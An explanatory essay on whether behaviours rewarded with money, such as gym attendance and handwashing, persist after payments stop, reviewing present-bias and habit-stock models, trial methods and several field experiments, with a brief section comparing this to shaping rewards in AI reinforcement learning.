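# Do exercise and study habits last after the payments stop, and would rewarded investment last in AI training?

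## What it means for a paid behaviour to persist

Employers, insurers, schools and governments sometimes pay people to do things that are good for them, such as exercising, studying or giving up smoking. In the United States, 81% of large employers offer rewards for healthier behaviour, according to *Promoting healthy behaviour with financial incentives* (Lipman, de Buisonjé and van der Swaluw, 2026). Such schemes are much less common in Europe, and Dutch health insurers that tried rewarding exercise have scaled back because their programmes cost more than expected. Few payers can keep paying for ever, so it matters what people do after the payments stop. Suppose a university pays a student for a month to go to the gym. In the months after the payments stop, she may go more often than she did before anyone paid her, less often, or just as often.

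Each of these outcomes has a theory behind it, and *Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) sets out the theories as rival hypotheses for an experiment with students at university gyms. The simplest economics predicts that attendance returns to its old level, because the payment made each visit cheaper and ending it raises the price again. The usual explanation for attendance staying above the old level is a habit stock, the accumulated effect of past visits, which outlasts the payments and makes the next visit easier or more attractive. Attendance drops below the old level if the payment has damaged students' intrinsic motivation, their wish to exercise for its own sake. Researchers call this loss of motivation crowding out.

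The theories can all be true at once, which makes the outcomes harder to interpret than they look. Habit and crowding out have opposite effects, as Charness and Gneezy point out. If some students form a habit while others lose interest, the group's average can return to its old level even though no student has returned to hers. A trial made up mostly of students who never went to the gym before can hardly detect crowding out, because their attendance cannot fall below zero. Attendance could also stay up for reasons other than habit. Frey and Rogers (2014), in *Persistence*, list three other ways an effect can outlast its cause: a change in how people think, a change in how much money or effort the behaviour will take in future, and reinforcement from outside. A student who bought running shoes during the paid month, or who now has a friend expecting her on Tuesdays, might keep going without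 having formed a habit.

### Present bias

Exercise and study both require a sacrifice now and bring a benefit later. Any action of this kind is investment behaviour. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) uses the similar term "investment goods", with health club attendance as its example.

People are bad at investment behaviour partly because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads them to put off what they had planned to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that when 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off and work the eight hours instead. Ordinary impatience cannot produce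 this reversal, because someone who discounts the future at a constant rate would rank the two options the same way in February and in April.

The model they use, which goes back to work by Phelps and Pollak in 1968, adds one number to ordinary discounting. A person values a stream of good and bad days as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is how good or bad today is, u₁ is tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary patience. The factor β is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now, and a value below 1 means present bias. Set δ to 1 to keep things simple. In February both April dates lie in the future, so β shrinks both alike and seven hours looks better than eight. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight count only as 8β, and the person postpones whenever β is below 7/8.

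The same formula applies to the gym. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visit causes a student 5 units of discomfort today and brings 8 units of health later, and that β is one half. A visit planned for next week looks worthwhile. On the day itself, the health benefit counts as only 4 units against 5 of discomfort, so she stays at home. A payment worth 2 units at the door raises the total benefit to 6, and she goes, as she had planned. If the university pays her at the end of the month instead, the payment counts as 1 unit and leaves her undecided. In *Incentive-Based Interventions*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Meier (2020) use the theory to advise paying early and often, though they found the few trials of payment timing inconclusive.

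Present bias is therefore a good reason to pay the student, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour would last after the payments stop. Without the payment, she again weighs a benefit she values at 4 units against 5 units of discomfort. She will keep going only if the paid month changed one of those numbers. If practice cuts the discomfort of a visit from 5 units to 3.5, she goes without being paid. A temporary payment is attractive because it might only have to get her through the unpleasant first weeks.

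There is decent evidence that people do behave this way. Gneezy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 49.5% of participants chose a healthy snack for the following week, while 83% chose the unhealthy one for the same day. Gym members also seem not to foresee their own lapses. In *Overestimating Self-Control* (2004), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,978 members of three American health clubs. They report that members on a flat monthly fee of over $70 came 4.8 times a month on average, and so paid more than $17 for each expected visit when they could have paid $10 at the door. The natural explanation is that members were overoptimistic about how often they would go, though Charness and Gneezy suggest that some may choose the flat fee on purpose because it makes each further visit free. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2014), Acland and Levy asked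 people to predict their future attendance, and the predictions were far too high, which favours overoptimism.

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they don't foresee their own present bias and sophisticated if they do. A sophisticated person might welcome a payment scheme as a commitment device, an arrangement that holds her later self to the plan. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) concede that the present-bias model is clearly not correct but defend it as useful.

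### Measuring persistence

To measure a payment's lasting effect, researchers need to know what the same people would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The closest substitute is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a paid group or to a control group that earns nothing for the behaviour. Because only chance separates the groups, researchers can use the control group to estimate what the paid group would have done anyway. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* makes this point about school programmes. The researchers record behaviour during a baseline before any payment, an incentive period while they pay, and a follow-up after the payments stop.

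Here is an invented trial, in gym visits per week.

| | Baseline | Incentive period | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid group | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Control group | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The post-incentive effect is the difference between the groups after payment has ended, here 0.25 visits a week. The persistence ratio divides that by the effect during the incentive period, for the same people and the same measure. The ratio is 0.25 ÷ 1.0 = 0.25, so a quarter of the payment's effect remains. A ratio of 1 would mean that none of the effect had faded, 0 would mean that the paid group had fallen back to the control group's level, and a negative ratio would mean that it had fallen below that level.

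A scheme that adds four visits a week and keeps one has the same ratio as a scheme that adds 0.4 and keeps 0.1, so readers also need the visit counts. If the payment barely increased visits, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

Education researchers use the same measure. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) counts a mathematics gain of 0.30 standard deviations at the end of a programme and 0.10 a year later as 33% persistence. It pools 87 randomised trials of educational programmes, from preschool to drug-use prevention, and puts average persistence after six to twelve months at 46%. That figure is the slope of follow-up effects against initial effects. Across the trials, each extra 0.10 of initial effect went with an extra 0.046 at follow-up, on top of a constant of about 0.06. Dividing the average follow-up effect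 (0.21) by the average initial effect (0.30) gives 70%, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same outcomes. Persistence rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

### How a result can mislead

The most common problem is that follow-up ends before the effect has finished fading. Charness and Gneezy tracked gym visits for seven weeks after payment in one study and thirteen in the other, and had to stop when the school year ended. In the pooled trials of payments for smoking, diet and exercise in Mantzari, Vogt, Shemilt and colleagues (2015), *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors*, the effects lasted up to two or three months after the payments ended and not beyond. A trial that stopped at week eight could have detected the effect but missed its disappearance. Even a year may be too short.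 Gneezy and colleagues describe a reward scheme in Chicago Heights schools where students who had been just short of the targets were still ahead of their control group one year after the rewards ended, but not after two years.

Watts and colleagues found that the studies reporting late results had larger initial effects, so averages from follow-ups several years later come from a favourable selection of programmes.

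Sometimes a programme reduces payments without ending them. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* describes a walking app that cut its reward costs by 90%, after which users took only about 100 to 300 fewer steps a day over eight weeks. This is weak evidence about persistence because the app was still paying some rewards.

Dropouts can make a habit look much more persistent than it is. In the invented trial, imagine that the paid group began with 100 people and that the 80 who returned for the follow-up average 1.25 visits a week. If the missing 20 average half a visit, the true average is 1.10 and the persistence ratio is 0.10 instead of 0.25. In Charness and Gneezy's second study, 6 of the 66 people in the most demanding group dropped out, against 3 of the 42 controls. That difference is small enough to be chance, but these counts are worth checking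 in any trial.

Another mistake is to compare the paid group only with its own past instead of with the controls. In that same study, the control group, which had no obligation to visit the gym, went from 0.81 visits a week before the intervention to 1.10 afterwards, a rise of 36%. A before-and-after comparison of the paid group would have wrongly attributed a similar rise to the payment. It can also hide a real effect. If the controls slack off during exams while the paid group holds steady, the payment has had a positive effect that the comparison misses. Observational studies often cannot avoid this problem. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* reports on 3,835 inactive people who became more active during a one-week bonus, half of whom had relapsed within three weeks. Some of them would presumably have had a good week followed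 by bad ones without any bonus, but without a randomised control group we cannot tell how many.

In a small trial, a report of "no significant effect" after payment is weak evidence of no effect, because whatever survives a payment is usually smaller than the effect of the payment itself. If attendance in the invented trial has a standard deviation of 1.5 visits a week between people, the researchers need about 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the full effect of 1.0 visit at the usual 5% threshold. To have the same chance of detecting the remaining 0.25, they need about 565, since an effect a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many people. With 50 in each group, they would probably detect the effect during payment and then report nothing significant afterwards. A post-incentive estimate of 0.25 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.8 visits, which is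 compatible with complete fading and also with most of the effect surviving. Pooling trials helps only if enough of them kept measuring after the payments stopped. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a meta-analysis, found no effect on weight once the payments had stopped, but cautioned that few studies had reported any data from that period.

### Training by reward

Developers of AI systems also use rewards to produce behaviour, though not with money. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The weights store a policy, which sets how likely each action is in each situation. After removing a reward, developers may continue training on the remaining rewards, which keeps changing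 the policy, or stop training and use the model with frozen weights, which fixes the policy. A myopic agent is a system trained to count only immediate or very near reward. The extreme case corresponds to setting β to zero in the formula above, so that later rewards have no weight, whereas a present-biased person still gives them some weight and plans around them. Myopic training does not encourage exploring, gathering information or preparing for later steps when the reward for doing so arrives too late to count. A developer can get around this with a shaping reward, an extra reward given immediately for the investment itself. If the system comes to invest reliably, the question is whether it will keep investing after the developer removes the shaping reward and continues training.

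## Habit as a stock that past behaviour builds

The standard economic account of the habit stock is Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They wrote mostly about cigarettes, alcohol and drugs, but they also counted jogging and religion as addictive for some people, and their mathematics applies to both good and bad habits.

In their model each new act adds to the stock, S, which decays at a steady rate:

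change in S = c − δS

Here c is current consumption, such as gym visits per week, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past visits wear off. (In the formula for present bias, δ stood for patience. Here it measures decay.) A person reaches a steady state when her visits exactly replace what decays. Near a steady state, the behaviour is habit-forming if

(σ + 2δ)U_cS > −U_SS

U_cS measures how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of one more visit. U_SS measures how the benefit of extra stock changes as the stock grows. It is normally negative, because getting fitter does less for someone who is already fit, so −U_SS is positive. σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future.

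The inequality compares two effects of having exercised in the past. A larger stock makes today's visit more rewarding, but it also weakens the motive to build up the stock for later, because adding more matters less to someone who already has plenty. Past visits raise present visits only if the first effect is larger than the second. Fast decay makes this more likely, because today's stock will soon be gone and so does little to reduce the value of adding more. Impatience does too, because an impatient person cares less about later benefits. For someone who ignores the future entirely, the condition reduces to U_cS > 0. Such a person is still unlikely to take up jogging, so Becker and Murphy expect joggers to be future-oriented.

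### When a temporary payment has a permanent effect

The condition implies that going to the gym this week raises attendance next week, but it doesn't determine whether the increase lasts. A small invented model shows why.

The student in the earlier example weighs 5 units of discomfort against a benefit she values at 4. If each unit of stock cuts the discomfort by half a unit, she will attend without payment once her stock is at least 2. Each week the stock keeps 70% of its value, and it gains 1 if she attends.

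| Weeks attended in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 2.77 | 2.94 | 3.33 |

If the university pays her for two weeks, she enters the first unpaid week with a stock of 1.7. That is too little, so she stays at home from then on, and her stock drops to 1.19 and then 0.83. If the university pays for three weeks, she enters the first unpaid week with 2.19. That is enough, so she keeps going every week, and her stock climbs towards 3.33, where the weekly loss of 30% equals the weekly gain of 1.

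An interruption can reverse this. If she misses one week from the full stock of 3.33, her stock falls to 2.33 and she comes back, but a two-week break leaves 1.63 and she loses the habit. After only three weeks of attendance, one missed week is enough to lose it, because her stock falls from 2.19 to 1.53. She needs to attend six weeks in a row before she can miss one without losing the habit.

Suppose instead that there is no threshold and attendance rises smoothly, with each unit of stock producing 0.2 visits a week. After three paid weeks, the stock of 2.19 yields about 0.44 visits in the first unpaid week. Each week the stock loses 30% of its value and regains 20% through those visits, so both the stock and attendance shrink by 10%. A trial that followed her for seven unpaid weeks would record an average of about 0.33 visits a week. The researchers might report that a third of the payment's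 effect had survived, although it was declining towards zero. Paying her for longer would raise the starting level, but attendance would still decline towards zero.

In both versions, past visits encourage present ones, so both describe a habit in Becker and Murphy's sense. But a temporary payment can cause a permanent change only in the version with a threshold. When the stock decays, the effect lasts only if there are two stable states, one with the behaviour and one without it, and the payment is big enough to push the person past the threshold between them. A threshold can also arise between people. For example, two friends who each go to the gym only if the other does can settle into both going or neither going.

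Becker and Murphy make the same distinction. The simplest form of their model has one steady state, and if it is stable, the effect of a brief price change fades. To get more than one, they assume that the habit's pull weakens as the stock grows. This produces an unstable steady state, which acts as a threshold, and a stable one at a higher level of consumption. A temporary event can then "hook" someone permanently. Their example is a soldier in Vietnam who takes heroin under extreme stress and builds up enough stock to stay addicted after the stress ends. They acknowledge that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after returning home, though many did not.

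A threshold should split people into two clusters in the data, and Acland and Levy report something like this at a Berkeley gym. Among the students they had paid, one group's attendance appeared to barely change, while another's rose by 1 to 1.5 visits a week. This is suggestive, but some students in the first group may have swiped their cards to collect the money without exercising. Group averages are even less informative, because when students have different thresholds and miss weeks at different times, the average declines gradually even if each student stops abruptly.

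### Habit as a response to a cue

Psychologists usually define habit more narrowly. In the account associated with Wendy Wood and David Neal, a person who repeats an action in the same setting comes to link the two, until the setting triggers the action with little thought. For example, someone who always goes to the gym straight after her Tuesday lecture eventually walks there with little thought when the lecture ends. Acland and Levy cite an estimate by Phillippa Lally and colleagues that forming this link takes between 18 and 254 days, depending on the person and the task. A typical month of payments is near the bottom of that range.

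In everyday circumstances, the stock and cue accounts both predict that people who have done something often will do it again, but their predictions differ when circumstances change. If the student's lecture moves to Thursday, she has no reason to stop under the economic model, since she is as fit as before and the visit is no harder. On the psychological account, she has lost her trigger and may well stop. Eight visits at random times add as much to a stock as eight at a fixed hour, but a cue becomes a trigger only if it is consistently paired with the behaviour, which is the reasoning behind schemes that pay for a routine.

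The two accounts also differ on the effect of a break from the activity. The stock decays whether or not the student meets her cue, so a long holiday should weaken the habit. A link between a cue and an action could survive a holiday away from the cue and work again when she returns. The gain that Acland and Levy measured had largely vanished after a four-week winter break, which looks more like a decaying stock. But a new semester brings a new timetable, so the students may have lost their cues as well.

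In the psychological account, habitual behaviour is also less sensitive to its consequences. Becker and Murphy's consumer weighs the consequences of her choices at every moment and adjusts when she expects those consequences to change. A triggered response involves no such calculation, so news about next month's prices should not change it.

Even psychologists give habit, in the narrow sense, a modest role in explaining why behaviour lasts. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, suggests that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting change outside the laboratory. A runner can keep going for years without a habit because she plans each run and enjoys it, and a person with a strong habit can still give it up when something else matters more.

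### Persistence without a habit

At least three other things could keep attendance up after the payments stop. The student may have got past one-time obstacles to starting, such as registering and finding the changing rooms. She may have learned that she likes exercise more than she expected. Or she may have acquired a lasting skill, such as swimming properly, that makes every later visit more worthwhile.

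Acland and Levy point out that the economic definition of habit is broad enough to include some of these, because it covers any way that past behaviour raises the value of repeating it. The differences matter to anyone designing a payment scheme. If students merely underestimate how much they will enjoy the gym, a free trial or better information might work as well for less money. If they keep going because of friends they made there, the university should pay for group exercise.

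An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the number of paid visits and, after the payments end, closing the gym to a random half of the participants for a few weeks.

| Explanation | One paid visit instead of eight | Several weeks' forced break | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit stock | Much smaller effect | Effect shrinks or disappears | Longer breaks do more damage |
| Start-up cost | Same effect | No change | A guided first visit works as well as payment |
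| Learning that one likes it | Similar effect, if one visit is enough to judge | Little change | Expected enjoyment rises among those who continue |
| Lasting skill | Smaller effect | Little change | Lessons work as well as paid attendance |

In their second study, Charness and Gneezy required one group to visit the gym once in a month and another to visit eight times, and paid everyone the same amount. Among students who had previously gone less than once a week, attendance afterwards rose by 1.20 visits a week in the eight-visit group, 0.20 in the one-visit group and 0.31 among the controls. Requiring one visit therefore had no detectable effect, which is strong evidence against a start-up cost that a single visit removes. It is weaker evidence against learning and skill as explanations, since both might take several visits. Acland and Levy addressed the start-up cost differently, by also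 paying the control group for one visit in an initial "learning week".

Repeated health screenings don't seem to build a stronger habit than a single one. In *How Do Habits Form?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024) offered 4,799 university employees incentives for an annual screening over three years, and randomly assigned the incentives afresh each year. People who choose to attend twice are probably keener than people who attend once, and the yearly randomisation separates the effect of a second screening from that difference. Completing a first screening raised later screening rates by 32 to 36 percentage points, roughly doubling them. A second screening had no detectable further effect.

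Jones and colleagues conclude that one exposure carries people over a threshold, and they reject models in which each repetition strengthens the habit. The second conclusion seems safer to me than the first. Employees need to learn only once where to go and that the screening is quick and painless, so a single lesson, or the one-time effort of getting started, would produce the same pattern. I also doubt that something people do once a year could maintain a stock that fades within weeks, as the gym effect seems to.

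### Whether people see the habit coming

Becker and Murphy call addiction rational because their consumers know that what they do today will change what they want tomorrow. This means the theory can be tested before a price changes. Suppose a smoker learns that cigarettes will become expensive next year. If she understands her addiction, she should cut down now to reach next year with a smaller stock. A smoker who doesn't look ahead will change nothing until the price rises.

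Economists long tested this with price and sales figures, and most studies favoured rational addiction, but the method turned out to be unreliable. *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) describes work by Auld and Grootendorst, who applied the usual test to milk and found that it, too, appeared to be rationally addictive. Prices tend to move together from one year to the next, which can make consumers seem to be planning ahead, and consumers may not even know future prices.

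Hussam and colleagues instead ran an experiment on handwashing with soap in rural West Bengal. Handwashing suits a study of habit because nearly every household owned soap and most knew that it removes germs, yet only 14% of respondents reported using it before eating. When the researchers asked why, 57% of households volunteered that they did not have the habit. The study covered 2,943 households in 105 villages. Some received a wall-mounted soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that logged the time of every press, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

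Some of the households with dispensers also earned a ticket for each day they used the dispenser around dinnertime, and could exchange tickets for household goods and children's prizes. Others received no tickets, but surveyors monitored their handwashing and marked the results on a calendar in the home. Both schemes ran for about four months. The researchers then told the households that the sensor was off, though it kept recording.

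Tickets raised the share of households washing at dinnertime by 24 percentage points compared with households that had only a dispenser. The difference was 22.5 points in the first month after the tickets ended and 12 points over the following two months, which gives persistence ratios of about 0.9 and 0.5. Monitoring had a smaller effect of 7 to 8 points, and the difference was 9.6 points in the month after it stopped. These ratios are high compared with those in gym experiments, but the households still had the dispenser and surveyors still refilled the soap, so washing remained very easy.

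To test for foresight, the researchers told some households, two weeks after installing the dispensers, that monitoring would begin in about six weeks. Surveyors marked the exact date on the household's calendar and dispenser. Other households did not know of any such date. Until monitoring began, both groups had the same immediate incentives to wash, so a household had reason to wash more only if it expected practice to make washing easier during the monitored period. Households expecting to be monitored were 5.2 percentage points more likely to wash at dinnertime over the whole waiting period, and 8 points more likely in the last three weeks, a relative increase of 39%.

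A parallel test with tickets gave a different result. Some households already earning one ticket a day were told that they would soon earn three, but they washed no more in advance than households that were not told. Hussam and colleagues argue that this fits the theory, because tripling the tickets had little effect even when it happened, so households had little to prepare for. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that only one of the two comparisons provides evidence of foresight.

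It seems unlikely that many households thought the monitoring had already begun, because the researchers reminded them of the date at each visit and showed them a video followed by questions. A stronger objection to the monitoring result is that talk of monitoring simply kept handwashing on people's minds. Households awaiting monitoring washed much more on the days when surveyors came and then slipped back, which looks at least as much like a response to reminders as like a steady effort to build a habit. Hussam and colleagues reply that a visit draws attention to handwashing in every household, and that those expecting monitoring still responded more. But only those households heard about monitoring during the visit. Once monitoring began, the households that had prepared for it washed 3.1 points more than those that had not expected it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

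The experiment also helps test the rival explanations. Almost everyone already rinsed their hands before meals, so they had little skill to learn, and households had two weeks to get used to the dispenser before they heard whether they would be monitored. Families whose children's health improved most were no more likely to keep washing, which counts against the idea that families continued because they had seen it work. The published version, by Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), also supports the two main findings that the effects outlast the incentives and that people wash more when they expect monitoring.

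Gym-goers seem to have less foresight. In Acland and Levy's experiment, both groups lowered their attendance forecasts between the start and end of the paid month, but the paid students' forecasts fell by 0.42 visits a week less than the controls'. The paid students may have noticed the effect of the paid month only after living through it. Acland and Levy attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. The pattern appeared only in forecasts for weeks without further payment, so it is suggestive at best.

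Whether people foresee that practice will form a habit affects when to offer them money. Those who do will start practising as soon as they hear of a worthwhile future reward. Others will practise too little because they overlook part of the benefit, and a payment now can make up for the part they overlook.

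## Gym attendance after the payments end

Gym members swipe a card at the door, so researchers can count a participant's visits for months before and after a payment without relying on memory. Charness and Gneezy's experiments, which began this line of work, found a large lasting effect. Later trials have found smaller effects or none.

### The Chicago and San Diego studies

In the first study, Charness and Gneezy recruited 120 University of Chicago students from a mailing list for experiments, without mentioning exercise. All received a handout on the benefits of exercise. Forty then took part in an unrelated marketing study and served as controls. The other 80 could each earn $25 by going to the gym at least once in the following week. When they returned to the laboratory, half of them learned they could earn another $100 by going at least eight times in the next four weeks. The gym's records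 covered the eight weeks before the payments and the seven weeks after.

In this design, the students in the eight-visit group ended up with more money than the others, and perhaps more free time as a result, which could have raised their attendance without any habit. The second study, at the University of California, San Diego, removed this possibility by paying everyone the same $175 for attending three meetings, where the researchers took measurements such as weight and pulse. Only the number of required gym visits differed between the groups. Of 168 recruits, 156 came to all three meetings.

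| Visits per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, controls | 0.59 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
| Chicago, eight visits | 0.60 | 1.24 | +0.64 |
| San Diego, controls | 0.81 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 | +0.25 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 | +0.94 |

Attendance in the eight-visit groups rose by 0.67 visits a week more than among controls in Chicago, and by 0.65 more in San Diego. Extra income can't explain the San Diego result, and the similar gain in Chicago suggests that it wasn't the main cause there either.

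A minority of students accounted for most of the gain. In Chicago, 13 of the 40 students in the eight-visit group raised their attendance by more than one visit a week, compared with 3 of the other 80. In San Diego, the figures were 24 of 60 and 12 of 96. The threshold model of habit predicts roughly this pattern.

Nearly all of these gains came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. In Chicago, such students increased their attendance by 0.98 visits a week in the eight-visit group and 0.10 in the one-visit group, while attendance in the control group did not change. In the eight-visit groups, 12 of 27 such students in Chicago and 26 of 49 in San Diego became regular attenders, going at least once a week. The eight-visit requirement did not increase attendance among students who were already regular attenders, and Charness and Gneezy conclude that paying them is at best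 a waste of money. However, the eight-visit groups included only 13 regular attenders in Chicago and 11 in San Diego, and the 95% interval for those in San Diego runs from a loss of one visit a week to a gain of 0.6. Average attendance among those 11 fell slightly while regular attenders in the other San Diego groups went more often, which is the only hint of crowding out in either study.

Attendance did not clearly decline during either follow-up. In Chicago it was flat, and in San Diego weekly visits fell by 0.010 each week, too little to distinguish from zero. Charness and Gneezy calculate that at this rate the gain would take 120 weeks to disappear. This assumes the trend measured over thirteen weeks of term would continue through holidays, exams and graduation, so it is very weak evidence about the second year.

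The San Diego measurements also suggest that students exercised more, rather than just moving their exercise indoors. Twenty weeks after the first meeting, the eight-visit group had lost an average of 0.34 kg while the controls had gained 0.57 kg, and body fat diverged in the same way. The difference in weight is about what 15 extra gym sessions would produce. But in the students' own exercise diaries for the paid month, the controls recorded almost as many days of exercise (7.9) as the eight-visit group (8.6). Charness and Gneezy suspect that the diaries are unreliable. They may be right, but much of the gap in the body measurements arose because the controls got worse, so the evidence for a health benefit is weaker than the evidence for extra gym visits.

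### Assignment by arrival time

Charness and Gneezy describe the groups as random, but they assigned students according to when they arrived for their meeting. This is a poor substitute for random assignment, because students who turn up early may be better organised, and friends who arrive together may land in the same group. If friends also go to the gym together, the published tests overstate how certain the results are, because they treat each student as an independent case.

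Comparing changes in attendance removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being fitter to begin with. Arrival time could explain the result on its own only if, on both campuses, students who were about to take up exercise anyway tended to arrive at different times from the others. In San Diego, the controls started at 0.81 visits a week and the eight-visit group at 0.52, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Among students who had gone less than weekly, the controls rose from 0.25 to 0.56 visits a week and the eight-visit group from 0.20 to 1.41. Arrival time is a good reason to want a replication, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

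### The near-replication at Berkeley

Acland and Levy ran that replication at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 2008, with 17 months of gym records. They recruited 120 students and staff who said they did not regularly go to a gym. After dropouts and missing data, 54 people remained in the paid group and 57 in the control group. The controls, who earned money only for a visit in the learning week, correspond to the one-visit group in Chicago. The paid group could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. In Chicago, students could make the eight visits at any time in the month, and many put them off until near the end. In Berkeley, 43 of the 54 people in the paid group earned the $100.

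The Berkeley payment raised attendance by 1.45 visits a week while it lasted and by 0.19 a week in the eight weeks afterwards, a persistence ratio of 0.13. That is about six extra visits per person during the paid month and one and a half more over the following eight weeks. Acland and Levy also analysed the Chicago data by the same method and found effects of 1.50 and 0.64, a ratio of 0.43. Both ratios are uncertain. If we treat the effects during payment as exact, the 95% interval is from about 0 to 0.26 for Berkeley and from 0.18 to 0.68 for Chicago.

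Acland and Levy report that the post-incentive effects in Chicago and Berkeley are not significantly different (p = 0.06), but their test compares everyone in the two Chicago groups with a Berkeley sample that had almost no regular gym-goers. Among the Chicago students who had gone less than weekly, the eight-visit group gained 0.88 visits more than the one-visit group. The Berkeley effect was 0.19, and the published standard errors give a p-value of roughly 0.01 for the difference. The Berkeley study therefore found a much smaller effect among people who had rarely gone to the gym, the group with the largest effects in the Chicago and San Diego studies.

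The reason is unclear. Participants who swiped their cards without exercising probably explain little of it. Such people had little reason to enter the locker room, and when Acland and Levy counted only swipes there, the lasting effect rose only slightly, to 0.21. The Berkeley participants may instead have started with less interest in the gym. Nearly two-thirds of them had no membership at the start, whereas every student in Chicago and San Diego received one automatically.

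Almost nobody went to the gym during the winter break, and the article is inconsistent about how much of the gain remained afterward. The text gives the remaining effect as 0.047 visits a week, but in the regression table 0.047 is the change among the controls, and the difference between the groups is 0.096. By the table's figure, about half of the earlier effect of 0.19 remained. Neither 0.047 nor 0.096 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the fall from 0.19 to 0.10 could also be chance. The Berkeley data are consistent with a habit that collapsed over the holiday but don't establish that it did.

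Small payments for current visits raised attendance more than the earlier $100 payment did after it ended. Most participants received a coupon that paid them between $1 and $7 for each gym visit in one later week. A coupon worth $1 a visit raised attendance that week by about 0.6 visits, three times the remaining effect of the $100 payment, although the estimate is imprecise. Coupons worth $5 or more a visit raised it by over two visits.

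### What the wrong predictions imply

Acland and Levy asked participants to predict their attendance in specific future weeks, once just before the paid month and again just after it. They also inferred predictions from the prices participants put on the coupons, since someone who values a coupon that pays $3 a visit at $9 presumably expects to go about three times. The two methods gave similar results. Predictions made before the paid month were 2.5 to 5.5 times too high, and those made after it were still 2 to 4 times too high.

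Errors of this size suggest naive present bias, since sophisticated people and people with no present bias should both be right on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy fitted a formal model to the data and estimated that someone whose β is 0.7 believes it will be 0.9 from tomorrow onwards.

Self-control is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Predictions fell by about 0.7 visits a week between the two meetings, and they fell just as much when Acland and Levy compared predictions for weeks equally far ahead. Participants may have begun the semester overestimating their free time. But the second predictions were still at least twice actual attendance, so a month of experience corrected only part of the mistake.

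People who expect to exercise anyway have little reason to sign up for a scheme that would make them do it. This may be why gyms rarely sell a paid month of habit-building, even though such a month seems to have some effect. The same optimism puts a new habit at risk, because a student who doesn't realise that her habit will weaken over the winter won't plan her return in January.

The errors also mean researchers can't replace a follow-up with a questionnaire. In San Diego, 82% of participants thought payment would get them to exercise more, and 79% of those expected a long-term effect, but their answers hardly predicted whose attendance rose.

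### New members of a commercial gym

*Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2017) tested payments for new members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. Payments might be expected to work best just after people join, when they are optimistic and intend to exercise. Published reports of the trial give two sample sizes because the researchers randomised 836 new members, but the main analysis covers the 690 who agreed to take part.

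Members in three of the four groups could earn a reward by visiting on at least nine days in their first six weeks. The reward was a $30 gift card in one group, a $60 gift card in another, and in the third an item worth about $30, such as a blender or earphones, which the member chose on joining. The item tested the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they feel it is theirs. The researchers emailed these members a photograph of the item waiting at the gym with their name on it. The control group received a $30 gift card regardless of how often they visited.

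The rewards had a modest effect during the six weeks. They raised the share of members who reached nine visits by 9 percentage points, from about 48% in the control group. Average attendance rose by 0.14 visits a week, or less than one visit over the whole period from a base of 9.4, which chance could explain. The trial detected no advantage for the chosen item over money. The $60 card raised the share who reached the target by 12 points but barely raised average attendance, because more people came only once or twice than in the control group. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some members became discouraged and gave up early.

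In weeks 7 to 12, members who had been offered a reward averaged 0.18 more visits in total than the controls, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The effect during payment was too small for the persistence ratio to be useful. The ratio is 0.21 using the raw averages, 0.46 after adjusting for age, past exercise and other characteristics, and slightly below zero when counting everyone who was randomised, including those who declined to take part.

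This trial is weak evidence on whether paid visits build habits, because the rewards produced hardly any extra visits. Even if 43% of the effect had lasted after the payments ended, as in Chicago, the rewarded members would have made only 0.06 extra visits a week, and Carrera and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.29 visits a week between two groups. The trial does show that a modest reward for reaching a target is a poor way to get new members to the gym more often.

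New members' confidence may be part of the reason. They expected to go three times a week, but the control group went twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. On average, members thought they had a 79% chance of reaching nine visits, and those who could earn a reward for it were no more confident than those who couldn't. A member who is already sure she will earn the gift card has little reason to change her plans, and by the time she finds out she was wrong, it may be too late to reach the target.

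### Fifty-four programmes at once

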